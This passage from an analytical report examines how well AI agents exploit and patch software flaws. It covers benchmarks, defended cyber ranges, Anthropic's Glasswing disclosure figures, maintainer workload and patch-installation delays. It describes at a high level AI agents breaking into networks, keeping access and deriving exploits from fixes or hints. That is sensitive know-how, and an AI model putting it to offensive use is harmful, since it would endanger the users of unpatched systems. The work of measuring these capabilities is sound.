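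Much of the disagreement between BountyBench and EVMbench probably comes from what the agent is told at the start. BountyBench's patching agent receives a description of the flaw, while EVMbench's must first find the flaw in a large body of code. When GPT-5.2 was told which mechanism was broken, it patched 90.2% of the flaws in EVMbench, about the same share as the best agents in BountyBench. Hints also raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Agents that are told about the flaw therefore do very well at both exploiting and patching, and the gap between the two is small.

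Either starting point can be realistic. A maintainer who has just received a bug report has a description, but one checking code before release does not. The second task also demands more persistence from a defender than from an attacker, because one flaw can be enough for a theft, while an auditor has to keep looking for others. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stopped after finding one.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, challenged the EVMbench scores by testing 26 combinations of model and agent software. The best detection score was similar, at 47.5%, but the best exploit score fell to 61.1% and a different model came first. Most of the flaws came from audit reports that the models could have seen in training, so the researchers added 22 real attacks that took place after the models' release. The best agent identified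 the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. Five agents also tried to exploit each of the 22 contracts, with up to six hours per attempt, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

AI can score well above that zero on real, recent attacks, depending on the model and the help it gets. In CyberChainBench, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38.8% on exploits for attacks from 2025 or later, compared with 44.9% for earlier ones. Huang and colleagues also told the agent which function was vulnerable and what type of flaw it had.

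OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the EVMbench dataset and concluded that at least four of its "high severity" flaws were not exploitable. An agent that correctly ignored them would lose credit for detection. Four flaws out of 120 account for 3.3 percentage points, which is enough to reorder agents with similar scores but far too little to explain a 27-point gap between detection and exploitation.

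All these scores go out of date quickly. On EVMbench, the exploit score rose from 33.3% with GPT-5 to 71.0% with GPT-5.3-Codex in about six months, and the BountyBench models are now several generations old. The effect of the grading rules seems more durable, since requiring a working service reversed the result for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

### Conditions that stay fixed

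Even the stricter tests hold several conditions constant, including the number of attackers. A server in the Hack The Box contest faced one opponent for 15 minutes, while a server on the internet may face many over several months. If ten opponents attacked each server independently, each with the same 28.3% success rate, they would break into about 96% of servers. The real figure would be lower, because a server that withstands one attacker is likely to withstand similar ones, but it would still be well above 28.3%.

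The tests have no real users either. A program replays old transactions or checks whether the service responds, so a defender loses no points for slowing the service down or removing a feature the program never tries. Installation is still immediate, and Balassone and colleagues recommend that future tests add realistic obstacles such as staged releases and software conflicts.

Finally, attackers in these tests lose little by being caught. A failed attempt may waste time, but it doesn't expose their identity, use up a valuable zero-day or lead to an arrest. A test agent can therefore be much noisier than a spy who needs to stay hidden for a year.

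### Networks with and without defenders

Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, are closer to a real intrusion than tests of a single flaw. The 32-step attack mentioned above, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), runs on one. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. But AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. A near-complete run shows that a model can sustain a long attack when nobody responds.

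Some newer tests include defences. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack a defended network, and only Claude Mythos got all the way through, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Measuring how much the defences contributed would also require running the same models on the same network without them.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. Many of the researchers again work for Alias Robotics. In one set of experiments, the attacker had an hour to collect flags from simulated company networks. Without a defender, it collected all six flags on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30. An AI defender on one machine cut this to four on the small network but made almost no difference on the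 large one, where the attacker got between 18 and 21 flags by going through other machines with the same flaw. When a single defender had access to every machine, the attacker collected no flags on either network. Using Opus 4.6 as that defender cost less than $3 in model fees each time.

On the large network, however, the defenders got to zero by setting firewall rules that made every server unreachable. The range had no users for this to affect, but under the uptime rule in the Hack The Box contest it would probably have counted as a failed defence. The paper's "defence success" figure also needs careful reading, because it includes flags that the attacker would have missed without a defender. In one run the attacker collected the same 20 flags as it had with no defender, and the defence still scored 33%.

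Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran longer experiments on two networks from CYBER RANGES, which builds exercises for governments and armed forces. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. On a model of a company network, an unopposed attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, the attacker took over six machines in about 12 hours but still gained control of the central account system. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new staff passwords.

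The longer time is better evidence of the defender's effect than the smaller number of machines, because an earlier undefended session had also ended with six machines after some of the others crashed. The defended run also shows that the attacker had little to lose from being detected. The defender recorded more than 6,000 password guesses and blocked the attacker's address, but the attacker tried other routes.

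The second network represented a health provider and a government agency. With no defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both organisations. It took over nothing in a seven-hour session against Opus 4.6, which detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. A smaller defending model also kept the attacker out for almost five hours, although it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other protections that were already in place. Those protections may also explain part of Opus's success, but with only one run per combination, their effect can't be separated from Opus's.

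Researchers can test ordinary security settings more cleanly by switching them on and off. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) measures whether agents that have already broken into a system can install themselves and keep their access. On the same 128 tasks, turning on the systems' built-in security controls lowered the agents' success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. Agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and kept trying variations. The same controls can also hinder legitimate administrators, which the attackers' success rate does not measure.

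A defence can also prevent harm while the exploit still works. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), the defender plants false leads in a web application and redirects anyone it has identified as an attacker to an isolated copy. One attacking agent, ARTEX, produced exploits that worked on the copy but left the real application intact. ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. Each task was run only once, which is too few to show whether deception also made exploits less likely to work. The method depends on telling attackers from customers, and real organisations have to pay people to deal with false alarms.

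## Disclosure records: the delay between finding a flaw and releasing a fix

None of the tests above measures the repair lag. The fullest public record of it comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers with similar models could. Selected companies use the model Claude Mythos Preview on their own code, while Anthropic scans open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers.

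### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for the open-source part. It counts flaws at each step of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes the details only after an agreed period, here usually 90 days. These were the counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What it counts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models produced | Very little so far |
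| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that one of six outside security firms tried to reproduce | The firms' staff time |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings the firms judged real, including known flaws and ones the project won't fix | The models' accuracy |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers in 680 projects | Time to write reports, and how many a project can take |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered | Maintainers' time |
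| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers fixed, whether or not they replied | Time to write, test and release a fix |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, skipping the outside review stage, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. The other 1,862 reports came through the firms, which had confirmed more than three times as many findings. Some of the confirmed findings that weren't reported were already known, and many were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

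By 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported in 281 projects and 97 had been patched, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws with no recorded patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, more than six flaws were reported for every one patched.

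These counts don't measure how long a fix takes, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, states that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. At that point maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average leaves out the unpatched ones. A project that fixes one flaw in two weeks and ignores nine others has a two-week average, however long it ignores them. The share of flaws patched within 90 days of being reported would be a better measure, but the dashboard doesn't give it.

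The two snapshots allow a rough bound on the delay. By November, every report counted in May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no recorded patch. Some of the early reports were never valid, though, and Anthropic has since removed others as duplicates.

The term "patched" is also ambiguous. The dashboard describes fixes that maintainers have "created and released", but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a patch once it "has landed", which could mean only that it is in the project's main code. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research on security fixes that are in the main code but missing from a released version. Users of that version have no fix to install yet, so their repair lag continues.

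### The dispute over the ledger

The harshest criticism of these figures is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity. It uses Anthropic's ledger, the list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. Anthropic first publishes each entry as a cryptographic fingerprint, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the details, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends. Of 7,349 entries in November, Garrity counted 217 marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Only 15 more entries had been marked as fixed since early September, while the models had added almost 12,000 candidate flaws.

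KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, compares these numbers with the dashboard. Of the 629 flaws the dashboard counts as patched, the ledger marks 217 as "fixed". The dashboard's count had risen by 208 since September, not by 15. Its earlier figure, 421, appears in Garrity's post *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which treats the mismatch as a sign of careless record-keeping. Anthropic does not explain the gap, but its policy of withholding details for about 45 days after a patch may account for some of it.

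The ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 patches are probably both undercounts. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to search the code to find the fix. VulnCheck found 442 CVE records (standard public entries for known flaws) that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The choice of denominator matters even more. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, but maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The dashboard's 629 patches are 12% of reports, which is still low.

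Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as two of Anthropic's own findings that were the same bug. By that definition, Garrity misreads the jump in duplicates as proof that other people find and fix these flaws while Anthropic holds them back. The definition is a weak defence, though, because Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers. Anthropic's count of unreviewed reports fell from nearly 5,000 in October (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*) to 3,225 in November, after the clean-up.

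VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% "true positive rate". The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and it counts known flaws and "won't fix" cases as true positives. It therefore measures how often the models find something real, a lower standard than finding something new that a maintainer wants to fix.

Severity ratings differ more widely. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. According to the dashboard, Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But that sample covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious ones, so findings that a firm had downgraded were less likely to be included. In the May figures, which did not have this filter, reviewers agreed with Claude's rating for 69% of the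 valid findings it had rated high or critical, compared with 96% in the November sample.

Anthropic's main reply in May was that the 90-day periods had only just begun. This was a good reply then, but it no longer covers the reports from May. It still applies to newer reports. By Garrity's count, about 2,300 reports had reached maintainers by early September, so more than half of the November total may have been under two months old.

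All the parties have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Anthropic is reporting on its own programme, with reviews from firms it hired. KIberblick runs a small AI bug-finding service and contrasts Glasswing with its own record of 120 findings, 80% of them fixed. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the ledger alone, because the details of most entries are still unpublished. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, noted in mid-2026 that details were public for only 27 of 1,611 entries.

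### Owners, hired help and volunteers

Companies that fix their own code have been much faster. Anthropic's May update reports that business customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic considers weaker than Mythos Preview at finding sophisticated flaws. By the same date, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws found through Glasswing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its own browser, Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview.

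If the model's skill were the main limit, the stronger model should have produced more repairs. Anthropic's explanation is that businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. An owner can tell paid staff to fix a flaw immediately, without first persuading a stranger that it is real. SecurityWeek reports that a person must still approve every fix from Claude Security before deployment.

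The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic does not give the number of flaws these customers found, so their repair rate is unknown. Ordinary business software may also contain easier flaws than open-source code that experts have inspected for decades. The difference between open and closed software does not fully explain the contrast, since Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla, unlike most open-source projects, has employees to do the repairs.

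Whoever owns the code usually supplies the labour to fix it, but in Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits send engineers to check AI findings and write fixes with the maintainers of code neither company owns. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), projects accepted 37 patches in the first week. Trail of Bits' running total is 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Of these, 466 have accepted fixes, 213 have fixes awaiting a decision, and 1,357 have been confirmed or reported but have no fix under way.

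The accepted share is 23%, about twice the patched share on Anthropic's dashboard. The extra labour probably helped, but the projects had applied to take part, and not all the bugs are security flaws. Even after a patch is finished, someone who knows the project has to review it, and 213 fixes are still waiting.

Maintainers can fix flaws quickly when they have few reports to handle. Trail of Bits privately reported eight flaws to aiohttp, a Python networking library, and its maintainers wrote and accepted all eight fixes within hours. An average like Anthropic's two weeks may therefore depend more on how many other reports are waiting than on how hard the flaws are to fix.

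### The load on maintainers

In May, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. The load grew quickly at the curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that a team of seven was receiving three or four security reports a week. A little over a year later, Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026) described a period with about ten new reports a day.

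False reports, once the main complaint about AI, are no longer the main burden. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, calls the AI reports "typically accurate and correct", though far too wordy, and argues that their accuracy is why maintainers can't ignore them. Many describe combinations of settings that no real program would use, but curl can't simply dismiss these either, because if it refuses a CVE record for a genuine flaw, the finder can appeal and another body will issue one.

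Overloaded projects have changed how they handle flaws, in ways that leave users somewhat more exposed. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will help to assess and fix them, but concedes that attackers get "a slightly longer window of opportunity". By late November, Stenberg had counted more than 200 people who had contributed code that year, a record for the project. Reports had also slowed to eight in a week, none of them a confirmed vulnerability.

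The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, following a break that curl had called its "Summer of Bliss". Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript projects. The foundation had published 146 CVE records in 2026 by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. Its staff and volunteers watched for emergencies during the pause, and none came. Still, a flaw reported on the first day waited almost three weeks for ordinary work to begin, however quickly a model could have written the patch.

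### Reports without human review

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, a free service for maintainers who sign up. To avoid Anthropic's bottleneck in human review, the service sends them the models' findings unreviewed. According to the post, models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The capacity to check findings had not kept pace, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

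Professional testers examined 97 findings that an early version of Anthropic's free scanning service had rated high or critical in a trial. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. An engineer at OpenSSL told Pogorelec that a report with a working exploit attached is quick to verify. Maintainers hear of flaws sooner through the service, but they have to do the checking that hired firms would otherwise do. Anthropic therefore recommends it only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). Unreviewed findings have no fixed 90-day deadline.

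curl joined after Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in it, as Stenberg recounts, and received 45 reports at once on 5 November. VulnCheck used an interim count against Anthropic, in which curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports as vulnerabilities. The final verdict is in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
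| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to Anthropic's true positive rate, but only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities. curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered that share. Anthropic had rated all but one of the findings as low severity, so severity was not the main disagreement this time.

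The reports offer some evidence on whether AI-written patches shorten the queue, since many came with a proposed patch. A few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. The completely wrong report proposed replacing correct code with a version that would have created the flaw it described. Such a patch wastes a reviewer's time or, worse, leaves users exposed if the reviewer misses the error.

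Even so, curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems within two weeks. That is fast by the dashboard's standards, but its team is experienced and had just opened its reports to outside helpers, some of whom use AI themselves. Nobody has measured these effects separately. To do so, a scanning service could attach patches to a random half of its reports and compare how long fixes for each half take to reach a release. It would also have to count the hours that maintainers spend on bad patches.

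Senders can also reduce maintainers' workload by filtering reports before submitting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Someone still has to do the checking, however, and any real flaw that the filter drops stays unfixed.

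### Repairs and prevented attacks

Disclosure records can't show how many attacks the fixes prevented because, as Mosk argued, that depends on how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

Other people seem to find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings on the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have reported curl's 45 findings if Anthropic hadn't. But these people were trying to improve the software, and most of the curl bugs are of little use to an attacker. Still, if several researchers find a flaw with commercial models, an attacker with a similar model could find it too. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of its 442 flaws, which could mean that the flaws were fixed in time or that attackers had no interest in them.

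In Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw-finding model, the effect of patching depends heavily on missing numbers: how many flaws the software contains and how many of the same flaws attackers and Claude would find. If attackers search at random and independently of Anthropic, they might find 100 flaws in the software Anthropic scanned. If that software contains 10,000 flaws, 629 patches would remove about six of the attackers' 100. If it contains 100,000, they would remove fewer than one. If attackers instead use models that tend to find the same flaws as Claude, the patches could remove far more, but attackers could also exploit far more of the roughly 4,460 reported flaws that have no recorded patch.

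## Patching and incident data: the delay between releasing a fix and installing it

The best records of how long organisations take to install fixes cover the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps. CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of attacks, so organisations have more reason to fix these flaws quickly than most others. Delays for ordinary flaws are probably longer.

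### How long organisations take

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, it found that the median time to fully patch a KEV flaw had risen from 32 to 43 days across more than 13,000 organisations. The share of KEV flaws that organisations had fully patched fell from 38% to 26%, and the median number they had to patch rose from 11 to 16. The data end six months before Project Glasswing began, so they are a baseline against which to measure the effect of newer AI models.

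*The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with data, gives a median of only nine days. Verizon measures how long an organisation takes to patch a flaw fully, while Qualys counts every affected machine separately. If a firm patches 999 laptops on day nine and its one affected server on day 43, the median per machine is nine days, but the firm takes 43 days to patch the flaw fully. An intruder who needs only one way into that firm therefore has 43 days, much longer than a criminal who wants as many machines as possible.

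The nine-day median also leaves out machines that nobody has patched yet, the same problem as with Anthropic's two-week average for repairs. Survival analysis avoids this. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Applied to patching, it follows every vulnerable machine, patched or not, and reports the share still open after a given time. Qualys did this with more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations, starting the clock on the day CISA listed each flaw:

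| Days after listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The catalogue was new in 2022, so that year is a poor comparison. The last row makes patching look slightly better than it was because CISA listed some flaws less than a year before the data ended. Even so, patching clearly improved until 2024, then fell back in 2025 to about its 2023 level.

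The table also shows that patching slows sharply. In the first four weeks of the 2025 curve, organisations patched about 3% of the remaining machines each day. Between six months and a year, they patched about 0.2% a day. If the early rate had continued, less than 1% of machines would have been unpatched after six months, instead of 13.4%.

This matters for the small model above, which assumed a constant rate and applied Verizon's 43 days to single systems, although the figure describes whole organisations. If the 2025 curve replaces that assumption and attacks start on the day of listing, the share of systems lost despite a fix falls from 76% to about 54% with fifty attackers. With one attacker, the share stays at about 6%, and roughly three quarters of the first year's losses come after the fourth week, mostly from machines that organisations neglect.

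Qualys attributes the decline in 2025 to volume. The number of records grew by 78% in a year while the median stayed at nine days, so organisations seem to have worked as fast as before but had more to patch. The median is weak evidence for this because it leaves out the growing share of unpatched machines. The share still open a week after a scanner first detected the flaw on the machine is better evidence, and it rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%. But part of the growth in records may come from Qualys' customers scanning more of their machines, which would increase the number of records even if organisations had no more patching to do.

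Verizon's researchers suggest that patching may be near a limit. According to runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026), they write that organisations "at their very best" fix 30–40% of cases in the first week after detection, and they compare this to the speed of light. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Alex Pinto, the Verizon report's lead author, told an audience that patching faster is "impossible" and recommended measures such as dividing networks into separate parts. The first-week figure has hardly moved in four years, but the share of cases still open after four weeks fell from 44.6% to 27.0% between 2022 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a general limit. The limit, if there is one, probably applies to procedures in which people approve each update. Qualys sells software that automates these procedures.

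### How soon attackers start

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or fix to its first known use in an attack, and is negative if the attack came first. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated a mean of minus seven days for 2025, according to Kutscher's summary of its findings in *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

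Secondary accounts disagree partly because they measure from different events. Kutscher explains the negative number as exploitation before a patch is released. Qualys, using its own sample of 52 attacked flaws, counts from public disclosure, which can come before or after the patch. The two sets of figures should not be combined.

A few flaws attacked very early can lower the mean, so a mean of minus seven days doesn't imply that attackers typically have a week's start. Qualys reports that the 2024 mean was based on 112 flaws. In a sample of that size, a single flaw attacked 182 days early, like one Windows flaw in the Qualys sample, lowers the mean by 1.6 days. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) also shows skewed data, with a median of 5.0 days from a flaw's publication to its KEV listing in 2025 but a mean of 28.5.

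The larger problem is selection, because only flaws that somebody attacked have a time to exploit. Rapid7 confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and puts the exploitation rate at 0.8% of disclosures. Nobody knows of attacks on the other 99%, and defenders may have had all the time they needed to patch them. If AI helped vendors fix thousands of flaws before attackers noticed them, the average time to exploit would not improve. It might get worse, because zero-days would make up a larger share of the flaws that attackers still used.

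Figures for recent years also look worse than they will later. A report from early 2026 could include a zero-day attack from late 2025, but not a flaw that a vendor disclosed that same month and attackers first used in late 2026. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks these attacks, warns that its numbers may change as it learns of past incidents.

Installing a patch quickly helps even when the flaw was a zero-day. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and that three more did so afterwards. An organisation that updated at once was safe from the later three, provided that nobody had already broken in. Qualys counts a flaw as a loss for defenders if the average organisation patches it after the first known attack on anyone, which was true of 88% of its 52 flaws. But the first attack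 may hit a single ministry, while a clinic's risk depends on when attackers reach the clinic, which time to exploit doesn't measure.

These figures also describe a period before AI mattered much. Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI. By September 2026, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study of disclosure and exploitation statistics, had concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, as well as the types of flaws people find.

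### Fixes and rumours as clues

Attackers can compare the old version of a program with the patched one to see which code changed, work out the flaw, and write an exploit for systems without the update. This used to take a skilled person's time, so attackers did it for the flaws that seemed most valuable. An AI agent can do much of the work quickly and repeat it for every update a project releases.

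A flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, shows how soon a working exploit can follow a fix. The company told hosting providers about the flaw on 28 April 2026 and released a fix about four hours later. According to rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes* (2026), the writer's team worked out the flaw from the fixed version that evening to block attacks. A security firm published a working exploit 27 hours after the first notice.

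Keeping the flaw out of public view had not protected cPanel's users before the notice. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that one hosting company saw attempts to exploit it as early as 23 February, about 64 days before the notice. The time to exploit was therefore minus 64 days, but an exploit that anyone could copy appeared a day after the fix. Criminals then attacked cPanel servers at scale with ransomware, and for most of them the release of that exploit probably mattered more than the date of the first attempts.

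Attackers may no longer need the patch to find an exploit. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who works on the OCaml programming language, described using AI agents to find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the public patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account and a comment by the programmer Simon Willison that such speed appears incompatible with how open-source projects keep new flaws secret.

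This secrecy, known as an embargo, is part of coordinated disclosure. It gives maintainers time to write and test the patch, and it lets users install the patch on the day they hear of the flaw. Both benefits depend on outsiders learning nothing useful before the release. But open-source projects often discuss and store their changes in public, and each additional person who knows about the flaw might reveal a hint. If a hint is enough for attackers to find the flaw, a longer embargo gives them more chances to do so while users have no fix to install.

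InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's conclusion that patching and releases need to be faster. This would shorten the embargo but would not help users who install updates slowly, and rushed patches are more likely to break something. The evidence is also limited to one expert's experience with one flaw. An attacker who hears a vaguer rumour, or who knows the software less well, may find nothing. A useful experiment would give agents clues of varying detail about flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and measure how often each clue led to a working exploit. Paired evaluations that vary the hints come close to this, but their hints are usually far more precise than a rumour.

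### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The same problem arose on a much larger scale with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Details leaked before the developers released fixes on 21 October 2026, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the mass patching that followed around the world.

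Amazon traced the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October, four days before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. The attempts soon numbered in the millions, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). A much smaller network of honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, received its first suspicious request only about 16 hours before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026). The recorded start of an attack campaign therefore depends on who is monitoring and from how many places.

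Attempts are also much easier to count than break-ins. OffSeq's decoys can't be broken into, so they record only what attackers try. On 23 October, two days after the fixes, dozens of experts said no attempt had succeeded and most of the published exploits worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) also notes that the security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. Google's John Hultquist had not confirmed any break-ins, but thought limited exploitation might already have begun.

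Some attacks later succeeded, as SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and a threat summary by OffSeq (2026) mentions break-ins on network devices made by Palo Alto Networks. By Amazon's count of attempts, the time to exploit was minus four days. Counting only confirmed break-ins would give a later date, possibly after the fix. A database that records the earlier date would make it look as though defenders had no chance to patch in time, although most could still install the update before anyone had a reliable exploit.

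Many users couldn't simply install the fix, however. The flaws affected every PHP version from 5.4 to 8.5, but PHP's developers supported only 8.2 and later. They made an exception and released fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but people using versions before 7.4 had to upgrade, which can break a website written for the old version. OffSeq estimated that millions of servers remained vulnerable after the fixes came out.

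### Why installation is slow

A PHP fix can also pass through several organisations before it reaches the user. Server owners often get PHP from the supplier of their operating system, which prepares its own package. For an earlier PHP flaw, public since 30 July 2026, Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-17543* (2026) lists packaged fixes dated 4 August, but lists the old version 8.1 as "No Fix Planned". The owner of a network device that contains PHP usually has to wait for the manufacturer to release an update. If the manufacturer no longer supports the device, the only remedy may be to replace or disconnect it.

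Once a fix is available, most of the delay comes from the customer. An organisation may have to test the update with its other software, get approval, and wait for a night or weekend when it can restart the system. Qualys lists these steps as the reason the first-week figure hardly changes. Industrial equipment takes even longer to patch, because a factory or water plant may run for months between planned shutdowns, and a failed update can stop production or endanger people. It can therefore be reasonable for the operator to wait several months before installing a fix.

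Patching times differ more between products than between years. Qualys gives a median of 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the software on many routers and switches. For the Spring4Shell flaw, the mean was 266 days, more than five times the median. The slowest machines to be patched include forgotten servers, laptops that are rarely connected and equipment that no team thinks it owns. Organisations can't patch machines they don't know about, and the statistics omit machines that no scanner has found, so the real tail of slow patches is longer than the recorded one. These problems are worse in organisations with few staff.

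Averages across products can look much worse than averages across machines. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), from another data contributor, reports that more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched in nearly every product category, whereas Qualys found only 9% of cases still open after a year. The periods and samples differ, but the weighting probably also matters. Common products such as Windows dominate a count of machines, and many of those update with little effort from their owners.

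Automatic updates can remove most of this delay. In January 2017 the developers of WordPress, the software behind many websites, fixed a flaw that let strangers rewrite a site's pages. They waited six days to announce the flaw while automatic updates installed the fix. Attackers then defaced a great many pages on sites that had not updated. The same plan would be riskier today because an AI agent that read every update to WordPress's public code could notice the fix before the announcement.

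Automatic updates suit a website or a laptop better than a hospital's scanner, because faulty updates also install automatically, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Releasing an update to a small share of machines first limits the damage but leaves the rest exposed for longer. Lohn favoured using AI to test updates, and a model that did so reliably could shorten this stage.

### Deadlines

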